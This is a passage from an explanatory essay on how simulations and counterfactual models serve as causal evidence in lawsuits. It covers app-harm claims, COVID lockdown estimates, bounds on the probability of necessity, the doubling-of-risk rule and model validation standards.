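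Because users can switch between similar apps, separate estimates for two companies also do not add up to their joint effect. Removing only one of the apps may prevent very few cases, as with the two late-night apps described earlier, while removing both may prevent many. A claimant who sues both companies should therefore ask for a simulation run with both apps removed.

The same difficulty arises with the features of a single app. Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2020) showed this for pandemic policies in *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* In the models they studied, a policy's fitted effect is the average extra effect of adding it to the other policies in the data, which may differ from its effect alone. Likewise, the effect of autoplay estimated in an app that also has endless scrolling and night-time notifications may not hold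 in an app without them.

### Leaving the range of the data

The fitted parameter values describe the world that produced the data, and some of them would change if the product were absent. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy may fail under the new one. In a model of teenagers, one parameter might set how strongly a friend's low mood affects a teenager's own mood. If the expert fitted it to data from friends who mostly talked through the app, she has no particular reason to expect the same value among friends who meet in the park.

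The epidemic model has the same weakness. The infection rate that Mu and colleagues fitted for each week reflects whatever else happened that week, including people's own caution. If the simulation reopens workplaces but keeps that rate fixed, the simulated population stays as cautious as real people were under the closures. The simulation also keeps the recorded movement data, even though the closures had helped reduce that movement.

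This matters little for their purpose, because they wanted test problems with known answers and were not trying to evaluate real closures. They tested seven prediction methods on the workplace policy. The method that predicted case numbers most accurately made the largest errors in estimating the policy's effect, while the one with the best estimate of the effect was second worst at predicting case numbers.

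When nearly everyone uses a product, the expert also has to guess what non-users would be like. Suppose that light users in the app survey spend one hour a day on the app and heavy users three. At least three assumptions about people who spend no time on it fit the survey perfectly:

- Each hour adds the same risk. A straight line through the two groups rises by five percentage points an hour, so the risk without the app is 15 per cent. That gives 300 cases, and the app caused the other 200.
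- The first hour is harmless. The risk without the app is still 20 per cent, and the app caused 100 cases.
- Having no app at all leaves a teenager out of her friends' plans, and the risk rises to 22 per cent. That gives 440 cases, and the app caused 60.

To choose between these, the expert needs data on people without the app who otherwise resemble the users, perhaps from a region where it launched late. Surveying more users would not help. If she can't get such data, she can limit her claim to changes within the range she observed, such as heavy users cutting back to an hour.

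### When the rules contain the effect

A counterfactual run can also produce an effect that the modeller built in, as the model of eating habits in New York did. In the model that Mu and colleagues used, a strict workplace closure removes between 75 and 100 per cent of the contacts between co-workers, and a weak one removes at most 25 per cent. The virus spreads through those contacts, so strict closures are bound to reduce its spread in the simulation, whether or not real closures removed that many contacts. *Simulating hierarchical data to assess the utility of ecological versus multilevel analyses* points out that modellers need to know the true causal mechanisms beforehand, because they have to set up an agent-based model to reflect them.

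An assumption of this kind is harder to notice in a model fitted to real deaths. The best-known example is *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, by Flaxman, Ghani and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London. They studied 11 countries up to 4 May 2020, working backwards from recorded deaths to infections some weeks earlier. *The coronavirus response*, a critical account of pandemic modelling, quotes their main results, that interventions had averted 3.1 million deaths (range 2.8 to 3.5 million) and that lockdown had cut transmission by 81 per cent. It also relays a report that the Belgian state used the Imperial paper in a legal proceeding to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

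The model's central quantity is the reproduction number R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. For each country, it follows a formula:

R = R₀ × exp(−(α₁I₁ + α₂I₂ + … + βI\*))

R₀ is the value of R at the start of the epidemic. Each I is 0 until a measure, such as closing schools, comes into force, and 1 afterwards. Each α is the strength of one measure and is the same in every country. I\* changes from 0 to 1 when a country's last measure comes into force, and β is an extra effect of that measure, which differs by country. If a lockdown has an α of 1.7, for example, it multiplies R by 0.18, a cut of 82 per cent.

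In the formula, only government measures can change R. If people stayed at home because the news frightened them, the fitted model attributes that change to whichever measure came into force at about the same time. To simulate a world without interventions, the modeller sets every I to 0, and R stays at R₀. The simulated Europeans keep meeting one another as before, and deaths climb into the millions. The 3.1 million therefore combines the effect of the measures with the effect of everything people would have done on their own. Voluntary caution plays the same role here as the rival app in a product case. *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Flaxman, 2020), an earlier version of the work, explicitly assumed that changes in transmission were an immediate response to interventions and not a gradual change in behaviour.

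*Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* does not account for voluntary caution. Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) point out in a commentary that it also omits the automatic fall in R as the virus runs out of people to infect. This second omission is less serious, because the effect was probably small in the spring of 2020, when most Europeans had not yet caught the virus.

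Sweden is a good test because it was the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown, and transmission fell there anyway. Critics re-ran the original code for a comment in *Nature* and found that, in the fitted model, a ban on public events had cut transmission by 71 per cent in Sweden but by less than 2 per cent in the other ten countries. It is hard to believe that the ban worked so much better in Sweden than in Denmark. The ban was the last measure in Sweden, so the extra term β could absorb the fall. When the critics entered a different measure as the last one, most of the effect moved to that measure.

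How a measure was defined could change which one came last. In early versions of the model, Sweden's ban on gatherings began on 12 March, when the limit was 500 people, and in later versions on 29 March, when it fell to 50. The critics accepted that the measures as a whole had slowed the virus, but argued that these were introduced too close together to estimate each one's contribution from deaths alone.

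*Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions* (Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2021) compared models from the same Imperial group. Lockdown had the largest effect in the model based on the dates of government measures. In another, based on how much people moved about, it had little or no effect, because transmission had already dropped by the time lockdowns began. The range of 2.8 to 3.5 million therefore left out the uncertainty about which model to use. The comparison doesn't show that lockdowns were useless, since earlier government measures may have been part of the reason people stayed at home.

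Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) answered the *Nature* critics in *Reply to: The effect of interventions on COVID-19*. In January 2021 Flaxman gave a simpler argument, which *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021) reproduces. By then, he argued, so many countries had been through second and third lockdowns that the effects were "clearly visible with the naked eye", and he invited readers to guess from Ireland's curve when its lockdown had begun. Repeated lockdowns are better evidence than a single one, because a coincidence of timing is less likely to recur. But rising deaths can prompt both a lockdown and voluntary caution, so even a clear pattern may not separate their effects.

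### A lockdown one week earlier

In November 2025 Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry used a narrower counterfactual. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* concludes that the government should have imposed a mandatory lockdown a week before it did so on 23 March 2020. It adds that, according to modelling, this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, a 48 per cent reduction in first-wave deaths.

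This question is better defined than asking what would have happened with no interventions, because it specifies the measure, date, place and period. The actual epidemic was also closer to this alternative, so the model has to extrapolate less. But another simulation of a one-week shift, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, gives 34,385 fewer deaths by 1 June, which is 74 per cent of the modelled total.

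Simple arithmetic explains how the two can differ so much. If infections double every D days before a lockdown and then decline at the same rate whenever it starts, locking down a week earlier avoids this share of the deaths:

share avoided = 1 − 2^(−7/D)

A doubling time of three and a half days puts the answer at 75 per cent of the deaths, while seven and a half days puts it at 48 per cent. The answer therefore depends heavily on the growth rate in that particular week, which is hard to establish because few people could get a test and the government had already introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March.

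Those restrictions also make "a week earlier" ambiguous. The expert can move only the mandatory lockdown, or she can also move the advice to 9 March. The Inquiry says that earlier restrictions might have made the mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary, but its summary gives no estimate for that scenario.

The figure immediately drew criticism. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. Their criticism of the presentation has some merit, because the summary mentions modelling but gives the number without a range. Press coverage soon dropped the mention of modelling. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* says that, according to the report, the delay "led to 23,000 more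 deaths".

An article in UnHerd (2025) went further and called the estimate "simply not credible", citing a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier ones) in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3 per cent on average. An average over many places and dates is weak evidence about one week of rapid growth in England, so it does not refute the estimate. It is relevant, though, to the assumption that the lockdown stopped the growth. If people were already cutting their contacts sharply before 23 March, an earlier lockdown would have saved fewer lives than estimated.

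### Writing the question as a trial

Much of the confusion in these disputes comes from the question itself. A modeller can reduce it with the target-trial approach mentioned earlier, by describing the randomised trial that would have answered the question. Murray and colleagues recommend this especially where one person's exposure affects another's outcome, as with an infection or a feed that fills with classmates' posts. The description must then cover the whole group's exposure as well as each person's.

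For the app, it might look like this:

| Part of the trial | Description |
|---|---|
| Participants | All pupils aged 13 to 17 in 200 named schools, including those without an account |
| Two versions | The app as it was in September 2024, and the same app without autoplay |
| Assignment | At random by whole school, because pupils influence one another |
| Other products | Rival apps stay available, and pupils may switch |
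| Follow-up | Twelve months from the first day of the school year |
| Outcome | A new diagnosis of depression |
| Comparison | The difference in risk among all pupils, and separately among those without an account |

Nobody will run this trial, but each row of the table has to match something in the simulation. If the code has no rule for switching to a rival, the fourth row shows that the rule is missing. An opposing expert can also see that the simulation removes only autoplay from the app. A clear description doesn't supply missing data or correct a bad causal rule, so the expert running the simulation still has to try different models as well as different questions.

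Sharma and colleagues did this for pandemic policies. They compared two existing models and six variants with different structural assumptions, and checked how well the estimates held up in countries left out of the fitting. An expert on the app survey could do something similar on one page. Under Model A, she would report 10 cases avoided by a warning, 40 by a safer design, 100 by light use for everyone, and 60 to 200 in a world without the app, depending on what she assumes about non-users. If 70 per cent of heavy users would switch to an equally harmful rival, the 100 would fall to 30. Alongside these, she would report that every figure is zero under Model B, in which vulnerable people simply use the app more.

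## From a share of cases to one person's injury

Suppose a perfect randomised trial confirms Model A, in which heavy use of the app raises the risk of depression from 20 to 30 per cent. Of 1,000 heavy users, 300 become depressed, and one of them sues. The company's expert argues that 200 of the 300 would have become depressed anyway, so the chance that heavy use caused her illness is one in three. If he is right, she loses, because she has to show that the chance is more than 50 per cent.

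His calculation assumes that heavy use never protected anyone, which the trial did not show because it measured only the net change. Heavy use may have made 100 people depressed and helped nobody. Or it may have made 240 people depressed while keeping 140 others well, perhaps lonely teenagers who found friends through the app. Either way, 300 people are depressed with heavy use and 200 without it. But if the second account is true, heavy use caused 240 of the 300 cases, so the chance that it caused hers is 80 per cent. The net figure is therefore not enough for her claim, though it may be enough for a state suing over harm to its population. Attributable fractions played a part in New Mexico's case against Meta, for example.

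*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) uses a headache to explain the difficulty. It builds on earlier work by Dawid, Fienberg and the legal scholar David Faigman, who distinguished the effects of causes from the causes of effects. A trial finds that 30 per cent of headaches go within half an hour with aspirin and 12 per cent without. Ann, who has a headache, can decide from these figures whether aspirin is worth taking, which is a question about the effects of causes. If she takes it and the headache goes, whether the aspirin cured her is a question about the causes of effects. The answer depends on what would have happened without the aspirin, which nobody can observe. A court hearing an injury claim has to answer this second kind of question, but most research answers the first.

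### The range the data allow

The claimant needs an estimate of the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both the exposure and the harm did occur. It is the but-for test expressed as a probability. Write p₁ for the risk with the exposure and p₀ for the risk without it. If there is no confounding and the exposure raises the risk, the probability of necessity (PN) must lie within these limits:

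1 − p₀/p₁ ≤ PN ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − p₀)/p₁

The ratio p₁/p₀ is the risk ratio, or RR, so the lower limit can also be written as 1 − 1/RR. For the app, it is 1 − 0.2/0.3, or 33 per cent. The upper limit is 100 per cent, because 0.8/0.3 is more than 1.

The lower limit is set by the 100 extra cases, which heavy use must have caused. The upper limit is set by the number of people who would otherwise have stayed well, since heavy use can only harm them. Here there are 800 such people, more than enough to account for all 300 cases. The upper limit starts to matter when the outcome is common. If 80 per cent of heavy users sleep badly and 60 per cent would have done so anyway, heavy use can have caused at most 400 of the 800 cases per thousand. The probability of necessity is then between 25 and 50 per cent, and a claimant suing over lost sleep cannot win on these figures alone.

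Tian and Pearl show that nobody can narrow the limits without further assumptions or other kinds of data. A bigger trial would only reduce the sampling error in the limits. With 1,000 people in each group, that error would put the app's lower limit anywhere from about 22 to 43 per cent.

For the limits to apply to the claimant, she must also resemble the people in the trial, and her own decision to use the app heavily must give no further clue to her prospects. Dawid and colleagues describe how the second condition can fail if Ann takes aspirin only when she feels really poorly. Similarly, if a teenager scrolls because she already feels low, the trial figures may overstate the app's part in her illness.

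### How the random numbers settle the answer

An expert can simulate the same girl with and without heavy use, but whether she becomes depressed in both runs depends on how the program draws its random numbers. Using the same numbers in both runs reduces noise in the total, as described earlier, but the choice to do so can decide one person's claim.

| Random number in the run without heavy use | Depressed in both runs | Only with heavy use | Only without it | Probability of necessity |
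|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same number | 200 | 100 | 0 | 33% |
| A fresh number | 60 | 240 | 140 | 80% |
| 1 minus the first number | 0 | 300 | 200 | 100% |

If both runs use the same random number, anyone who draws less than 0.2 is depressed in both, and anyone who draws between 0.2 and 0.3 is depressed only with heavy use, so the app never prevents depression. If the second run uses a fresh number, the two outcomes are independent, and 80 per cent of the people who became depressed with heavy use stay well in the other run. If the second run uses 1 minus the first number, a low draw in one run becomes a high draw in the other, and nobody is depressed in both.

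All three programs match the trial on average and give the same net total of 100 cases. The claimant loses under the program that uses the same number and wins under the other two. The programs differ by about one line of code, which a programmer might write for speed without thinking about individual claims.

Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, describe the theory behind the first two programs. One approach assumes that a person's background characteristics fully determine the outcome and are the same in both worlds. The other lets chance operate separately in each world. Dawid and Musio write that the choice of what the two worlds share is "a matter of imagination rather than science". *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) gives ways to estimate a single figure by assuming either that the exposure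 never prevents the harm or that the two outcomes are independent once the analyst has allowed for measured characteristics. The paper warns that both assumptions may be false.

For an app, 80 per cent looks too high, because a girl who becomes depressed with heavy use was probably at above-average risk without it. The 33 per cent figure looks too low, because some teenagers probably do benefit from the app. The true figure may well lie between the two, but the legal threshold does too, so the range doesn't show whether the threshold is met.

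A company can weaken its own defence by showing that its app helps some users. Suppose the trial finds that heavy use prevented 60 cases among lonely teenagers. To produce a net increase of 100, it must have caused at least 160 cases among everyone else. If nothing is known about whether a claimant was lonely, the lower limit on the probability that the app caused their case rises from 33 to 53 per cent.

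Goyal and colleagues propose calculating the probability of necessity from paired runs of a simulated online community, and they list liability assessment among the uses. In their example, 30 per cent of discussion threads turn into severe harassment without a bot that responds to the first uncivil message, and 8 per cent do with it. They put the probability of necessity at 73 per cent, assuming that the bot never makes a thread worse. They acknowledge that 73 per cent is only a lower limit if the bot makes some threads worse, and suggest looking for such threads in the simulation. But if each run uses fresh random numbers, about 56 threads in 1,000 would turn into severe harassment only in the run with the bot, purely by chance. If both runs use the same random numbers, a simple simulation might show no such threads, and neither result is evidence about real threads.

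### The rule that risk must double

If the risk ratio is above two, the lower limit is above 50 per cent. Many American courts have made this a rule of proof. The best-known example concerns Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy made by Merrell Dow. In 1995, after the Supreme Court had sent *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* back for reconsideration, a federal appeals court ruled (43 F.3d 1311) that the families had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk of limb defects. Such defects occur in about one in 1,000 births, so the families had to show a rate above two in 1,000 births to mothers who took the drug, which none of their experts on population studies claimed.

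The Texas Supreme Court adopted a similar approach in another Bendectin case, *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997). Justice Hecht (2011) applied it to the painkiller Vioxx in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza, et al* and found the evidence insufficient. A doubled risk is not always enough in Texas either. Claimants must also resemble the people in the studies and exclude other plausible causes with reasonable certainty, according to a passage of that ruling quoted by Tortini, a blog by a defence-side lawyer.

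The doubling test is also used well beyond Texas. Tortini's blog post *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* cites a 1982 swine flu case in which a federal court used a doubled risk in favour of people injured by the vaccine. Courts in Quebec converted the test into a minimum number of cigarettes smoked, and *Methods to recognize work-related cancer in workplaces* reports that some national insurance schemes use it for occupational cancers. But Tortini's post also lists appeal rulings against a doubling test in litigation over radiation from Three Mile Island and Hanford.

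The mathematics supports only half of the rule. A ratio above two is enough, provided there is no confounding and the claimant is typical of the people studied. Tian and Pearl call this a conservative reading of "more probable than not". In a French study of over a million diabetic patients, discussed by Dawid and colleagues, those taking the drug benfluorex went to hospital with heart valve disease 3.1 times as often as the others. If the drug explained the whole difference, the probability of necessity would be at least 68 per cent. But the study's adjustments for other differences between the patients were fairly crude.

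A ratio below two, such as the app's 1.5, does not settle the question. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean ruling about smoking, makes the same point and adds that courts should weigh the ratio alongside the other evidence. The appeals court in the Bendectin case went further, writing that a ratio below two "actually tends to disprove legal causation", which is true only if the lower limit is the correct value.

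The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins also object that an exposure may bring forward an illness that would have come anyway. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that courts count an exposure as a cause if the injury would have happened later without it. Studies that count cases can miss this. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* describes a hypothetical man who dies during a study because of an exposure, and an unexposed twin who dies later but still before the study ends. Each group has one death, so the risk ratio is one, although the exposure shortened the first man's life by years.

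Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that epidemiologists can calculate the risk ratio separately for each period after the exposure begins. That helps in some cases. Suppose 40 of 1,000 teenagers would become depressed each year, and heavy use brings every case forward by a year, except those already due in the first year. The first year then has 80 cases, and each later year still has 40. Over five years, the ratio is only 1.2, but a year-by-year comparison shows that the risk doubled in the first year. The same comparison shows almost no effect in the next four years, even though all 160 of those cases came a year early.

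Tortini makes a stronger reply, which is that such objections may be true but the burden of proof remains on the claimant, who can commission a study of the relevant subgroup. If she has only a ratio of 1.5, she has shown a probability of at least 33 per cent that the app caused her injury, but has not shown that it exceeds 50. She then loses for lack of evidence, without a finding that the app probably did not harm her.

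The Bendectin ruling allows for this in a footnote. If smoking raises the risk of some birth defect 1.5 times and drinking raises it 1.8 times, a mother who smokes but never drinks can ask for a comparison among non-drinkers only. Drinking doesn't add to the background risk in that group, so her ratio may be above two. In another footnote, the court concedes that the rule will produce unjust results. If a drug less than doubles the risk, some people it injured will get nothing. If the court instead compensated everyone who might have been affected, most of the money would go to people the drug had not injured.

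Judges also disagree about how much weight to give the number. The dissent in *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific* (Texas Supreme Court, 2014) objected that the majority had thrown out a jury's verdict because an asbestos victim's family had not shown an exposure large enough to double the risk. It argued that *Havner* had offered doubling as an alternative way to prove a case, and that the majority had wrongly merged it with the substantial-factor test.

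### A calculator that pays on the upper limit

The United States uses a Monte Carlo calculator called NIOSH-IREP to decide claims from nuclear weapons workers with cancer. According to *Guidelines for Determining the Probability of Causation* (2002), the health department, HHS, writes the guidelines and sets the methods for estimating each worker's radiation dose, and the Department of Labor applies them to claims. Officials enter details such as the worker's year of birth, sex, type of cancer, date of diagnosis and yearly doses, plus smoking history for lung cancer. Most of the underlying risk estimates come from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan.

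The current rules, in eCFR's *Guidelines for Determining Probability of Causation* (2002), use this formula:

probability of causation = extra risk from radiation / (baseline risk + extra risk from radiation)

This is 1 − 1/RR again, so the scheme treats the lower limit of the probability of necessity as its actual value. The program draws values for everything it treats as uncertain, including the dose, the link between dose and cancer, the differences between the Japanese and American populations, and the role of other risks such as smoking. The Department of Labor accepts the claim if the 99th percentile of the results is at least 50 per cent, or roughly, if at least one draw in a hundred reaches 50 per cent.

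Suppose a worker's middle estimate is an extra risk equal to a quarter of the baseline, which makes the probability of causation 20 per cent. If his dose records are poor, the draws will be widely spread. The 99th percentile might be an extra risk of 1.25 times the baseline, or a probability of 56 per cent, so he qualifies. A colleague with the same middle estimate but better records might have a 99th percentile of 39 per cent and get nothing. Uncertainty helps claimants in this scheme, but in an ordinary lawsuit it hurts whoever has the burden of proof.

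Congress chose this generosity when it set up the scheme in 2000, requiring in the Act both the 50 per cent test and the use of the upper 99 per cent limit. HHS made further choices that favour claimants. For instance, if doctors know where a cancer has spread but not where it started, officials use the likely starting point that gives the highest probability. Because these are policy decisions about who should bear the doubt, an expert in an ordinary lawsuit can't cite them as a reason for quoting the top of her own range.

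Relying on the 99th percentile also makes the result sensitive to chance, because only 20 of the 2,000 draws lie above it. NIOSH's *Probability of Causation (PC) News & Updates* reported in August 2024 that the institute had been examining the percentile's precision, which matters when a claim's result is close to 50 per cent. More draws would make the percentile more precise, but they would not settle whether 1 − 1/RR is the right quantity. South Korea has calculated probabilities of causation for compensation cases since 2005, according to *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018).

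### What logs and timing can add

Together, a social media company's experiments and logs may narrow the range considerably. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of every 1,000 die without it. From the trial alone, the lower limit on the probability that the drug caused the death of a patient who took it is only 12.5 per cent.

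Outside the trial, half the patients choose the drug. Of every 1,000 who take it, two die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who don't. That makes 15 deaths per 1,000 patients overall, 14 of them among people who avoided the drug. According to the trial, 14 per 1,000 would have died if nobody had taken it. The people who avoided the drug account for all of those deaths, so every user who died would have lived without it, which makes the probability of necessity 100 per cent.

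Tian and Pearl chose the figures to make the point, and real ones will seldom give such a clear result. The result is also sensitive to small changes. If the death rate without the drug were 14.5 per 1,000, the lower limit would fall to 50 per cent. The method also assumes that the trial patients are like the patients outside the trial. That is a demanding assumption when the trial is a company's two-week test and the observational data cover its users' habits over several years.

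Facts about the claimant can help too. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 heavy users in the app trial were 13 or 14 years old. Of these, 120 became depressed, and 20 would have done so with light use. Among the 800 older users, 180 became depressed, and 180 would have done so with light use. The lower limit is therefore 1 − 20/120, or 83 per cent, for a claimant aged 13 and zero for one aged 17. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower limits from measured characteristics in this way, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does so from partial knowledge of the causal structure. An expert who tries enough characteristics will find some subgroup with a high ratio by chance, so she should choose the subgroups before seeing the results.

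Logs can also show the steps between exposure and injury. A claimant might argue that the app's night-time notifications woke her and that months of broken sleep made her depressed. Confirming each step strengthens her case, but often only slightly. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) considers a medicine that raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds. For a healthy child who took it, the probability that the medicine was responsible is between 50 and 100 per cent. Confirming every step in a very long chain of similar steps may raise the lower limit only to 58 per cent, because each step could still have happened without the one before.

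Evidence that a step did not happen can change the probability much more, sometimes reducing it to zero. If the phone's log shows that notifications were off at night, they did not wake her. The app might still have harmed her in another way, but she would need evidence for that. Likewise, if a doctor diagnosed her depression before she opened her account, the app did not cause its onset, though it may have caused a later relapse.

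The range can be much narrower for a driverless car. The car may log its speed and position, what its sensors detected, and when it braked. Engineers can simulate the crash as it happened and again with the car braking half a second earlier, using the recorded road and traffic both times instead of random draws. The main uncertainty left is how other people would have reacted. For example, a pedestrian who saw the car slowing might have stepped back or kept walking.

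## Testing whether a model deserves belief

Models A and B fit the app survey equally well but disagree about whether the app harmed anyone. An expert who relies on one of them has to give a court some reason to prefer it to the other. Modellers have several kinds of test for this, some much harder to pass than others:

| Test | What it asks about the app model | Model A (heavy use does harm) | Model B (it does not) |
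|---|---|---|---|
| Code verification | Does the program do what its author intended? | Yes | Yes |
| Expert plausibility | Do psychiatrists find the rules believable? | Yes | Yes |
| Fit to the calibration data | Does it reproduce the survey? | Yes | Yes |
| Fit to held-out data | Does it match other users from the same period? | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction of later events | Does it match next year's survey? | Yes, if habits stay the same | Yes, if habits stay the same |
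| Reproduction of an experiment | If 500 randomly chosen heavy users cut back, how many are depressed afterwards? | 100 | 150 |

### What each test can show

Code verification looks for programming mistakes, such as a line that counts every heavy user twice. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) report in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that some published findings from agent-based models turned out to result from software bugs. Verification does not test the theory that the program implements, which can be wrong even if the code has no bugs.

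An expert can reject absurd rules, such as one that makes people depressed after a single video. But she would probably accept both models here, since bad sleep can contribute to depression and unhappy people do scroll at night. A good fit to the survey adds little support for either model, because the modeller adjusted the numbers to produce it.

Holding back part of the data catches a different mistake. A model with many adjustable values can fit the accidents of one sample, and it will then predict badly for people the modeller left out. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes how this test goes wrong when groundwater modellers use it. Some fit the model to one part of their data and compare it with the other. The comparison is usually disappointing, so they adjust the model again, which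 turns the second part into calibration data too. Even if the modeller looks at the held-out data only once, the people in it have the same habits and vulnerabilities as everyone else, so Model B predicts them as well as Model A does.

Predicting later events is harder, because the world may change in the meantime. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five groundwater models, none of which accurately predicted what happened later. In several cases, the modellers had calibrated them on records too short to show the natural range of conditions. Still, a model can forecast well without capturing what causes the outcome. A barometer helps forecast rain, but moving its needle doesn't change the weather. In the epidemic benchmark described earlier, the method that forecast case numbers best made the largest errors in estimating the policy's effect.

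A claim that the app caused harm is a claim about what would happen if someone changed people's use of it. Most of these tests compare the model with data from people whose use nobody changed. In those data, vulnerable people use the app more than others, and Model B explains the pattern as well as Model A does. An experiment breaks the link between vulnerability and use by choosing at random who cuts back. If 500 heavy users cut back and 500 carry on, Model A predicts a gap of ten percentage points in depression and Model B predicts none. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than six points, so the result would distinguish the models. Reproducing an experiment therefore provides direct evidence about causation, while the other tests provide only indirect evidence. The nearest substitute is a later event that changes people's use for an unrelated reason, such as a long outage.

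The modeller has to make her prediction before she sees the experiment's result. If she adjusts the model until it matches, she has only recalibrated it and needs a second experiment to test it. A correct prediction supports the model only for changes like the one in the experiment. A trial in which people cut back from three hours a day to one gives little information about people who never had the app.

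### Changing the assumptions, and looking for impossible effects

When no experiment exists, an expert can still find out which assumptions her result depends on. Sensitivity analysis means changing an assumption, running the model again and seeing how much the result changes. Changing one assumption at a time takes few runs but can miss assumptions that matter only in combination. For example, a model might assume that nobody would switch to a rival app and that the rival is harmless, and estimate that removing the app would avoid 100 cases. Changing either assumption alone leaves the estimate at 100, but it falls to 30 if 70 per cent of heavy users switch and the rival is harmful. Testing every combination soon takes a large number of runs, since ten assumptions with three possible values each require 59,049.

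The analysis is most useful when it includes doubts about the causal structure. In the app survey, the expert could first assume that 20 per cent of both heavy and light users are vulnerable, which gives Model A's 100 cases. Each increase of five percentage points among heavy users removes 25 cases, leaving none at 40 per cent. She still wouldn't know the true percentage, but the court would know that it decides the case and that someone could measure it.

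A negative control, which is an outcome that the product cannot have affected, can provide evidence on that point. The expert compares heavy and light users on this outcome in the same way as before and should find no difference. Suppose the survey also asked about serious anxiety in primary school, before anyone had an account. If 18 per cent of vulnerable people had it and 3 per cent of the others did, Model B predicts 90 cases among the 1,000 heavy users and 60 among the 1,000 light users. Heavy use then appears to raise the risk of childhood anxiety by half, the same increase as for depression, even though the heavy use began years after the anxiety. Model A gives no reason to expect a difference.

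A failed negative control shows that something besides the app distinguishes the two groups, though the app may also cause harm. Passing the test is reassuring only if the suspected confounder also affects the control outcome. If the suspected confounder is a family history of depression, short-sightedness would be a poor control outcome because the two have no obvious connection.

### Can anyone validate a complex model?

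Oreskes and colleagues argue that nobody can validate a model, if validating it means establishing that it represents the real world accurately. Their examples come from hydrology and geochemistry, including plans to store nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but they intend the argument to be general. A natural system is open, meaning that its modellers never know all the inputs and something they left out can always affect the result. More than one model can produce the same output, and two errors can cancel each other and make a faulty model look right. Treating a match as proof is also a logical mistake. If an app causes depression, its heavy users will be more depressed, but finding that they are more depressed does not prove that the app is the cause. Modellers also keep adjusting the model to fit new data, which produces what Oreskes and colleagues call "forced empirical adequacy".

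Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists described validating a model as essential and others as impossible. The usual reply to those who call it impossible is that a model only has to be good enough for its purpose. For example, a street map with the wrong building heights is fine for finding the station. Larooij and Törnberg quote a definition of this kind from the simulation specialist Robert Sargent, who asks whether the output is accurate enough for the intended use in the range of situations where people will apply the model.

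Oreskes and colleagues anticipated this reply. Researchers at Yucca Mountain had proposed that a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal rules, which leaves open whether the rules are adequate. A hydrologist had suggested relaxing the required accuracy if the data could not support it. Under either standard, somebody has to decide what is acceptable, and that person may have an interest in the answer.

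The reply is right in principle. A civil court decides what is more likely than not, and Oreskes and colleagues accept that successful tests can make a model more probable. A lawsuit also sets the model's purpose, so the expert can write down the accuracy she needs before she tests anything. But a model that is fit for one purpose may not be fit for another. Models A and B are both fit for forecasting next year's depression rate, but at least one of them is useless for deciding whether the app is to blame. Oreskes and colleagues also advise scientists to be suspicious when asked to use a model to validate a predetermined result, which is close to what some expert witnesses do.

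### More proof where mistakes cost more

Engineers have a procedure for judging whether a model is fit for its purpose. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers sets it out in a standard called V&V 40 (for verification and validation). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends the standard in its guidance for makers of medical devices, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). The manufacturer first states the question and what the model will contribute to the answer. It then rates the risk of relying on the model. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence the manufacturer should provide for the model.

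The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence, and on how serious a wrong decision would be. If a company simulates the stress on an implant, a mistake in the simulation may do little damage if the company also tests the implant in a laboratory, but could kill someone if the simulation replaces that test.

The 2023 guidance covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms. It does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. But the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI models in decisions about drugs uses the same two ratings, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains.

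None of this binds a court hearing a claim against a social media company, but the court could easily apply the same method. Rough tests may be enough for a simulation that merely illustrates the result of a randomised trial, because it has little influence, but one that is the only evidence for billions of dollars in damages ought to pass the hardest tests available. The ordinary civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", is the same for small and large claims, so judges who want stricter testing for bigger decisions would have to ask for it when they assess whether the expert's method is reliable.

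### Simulated shoppers

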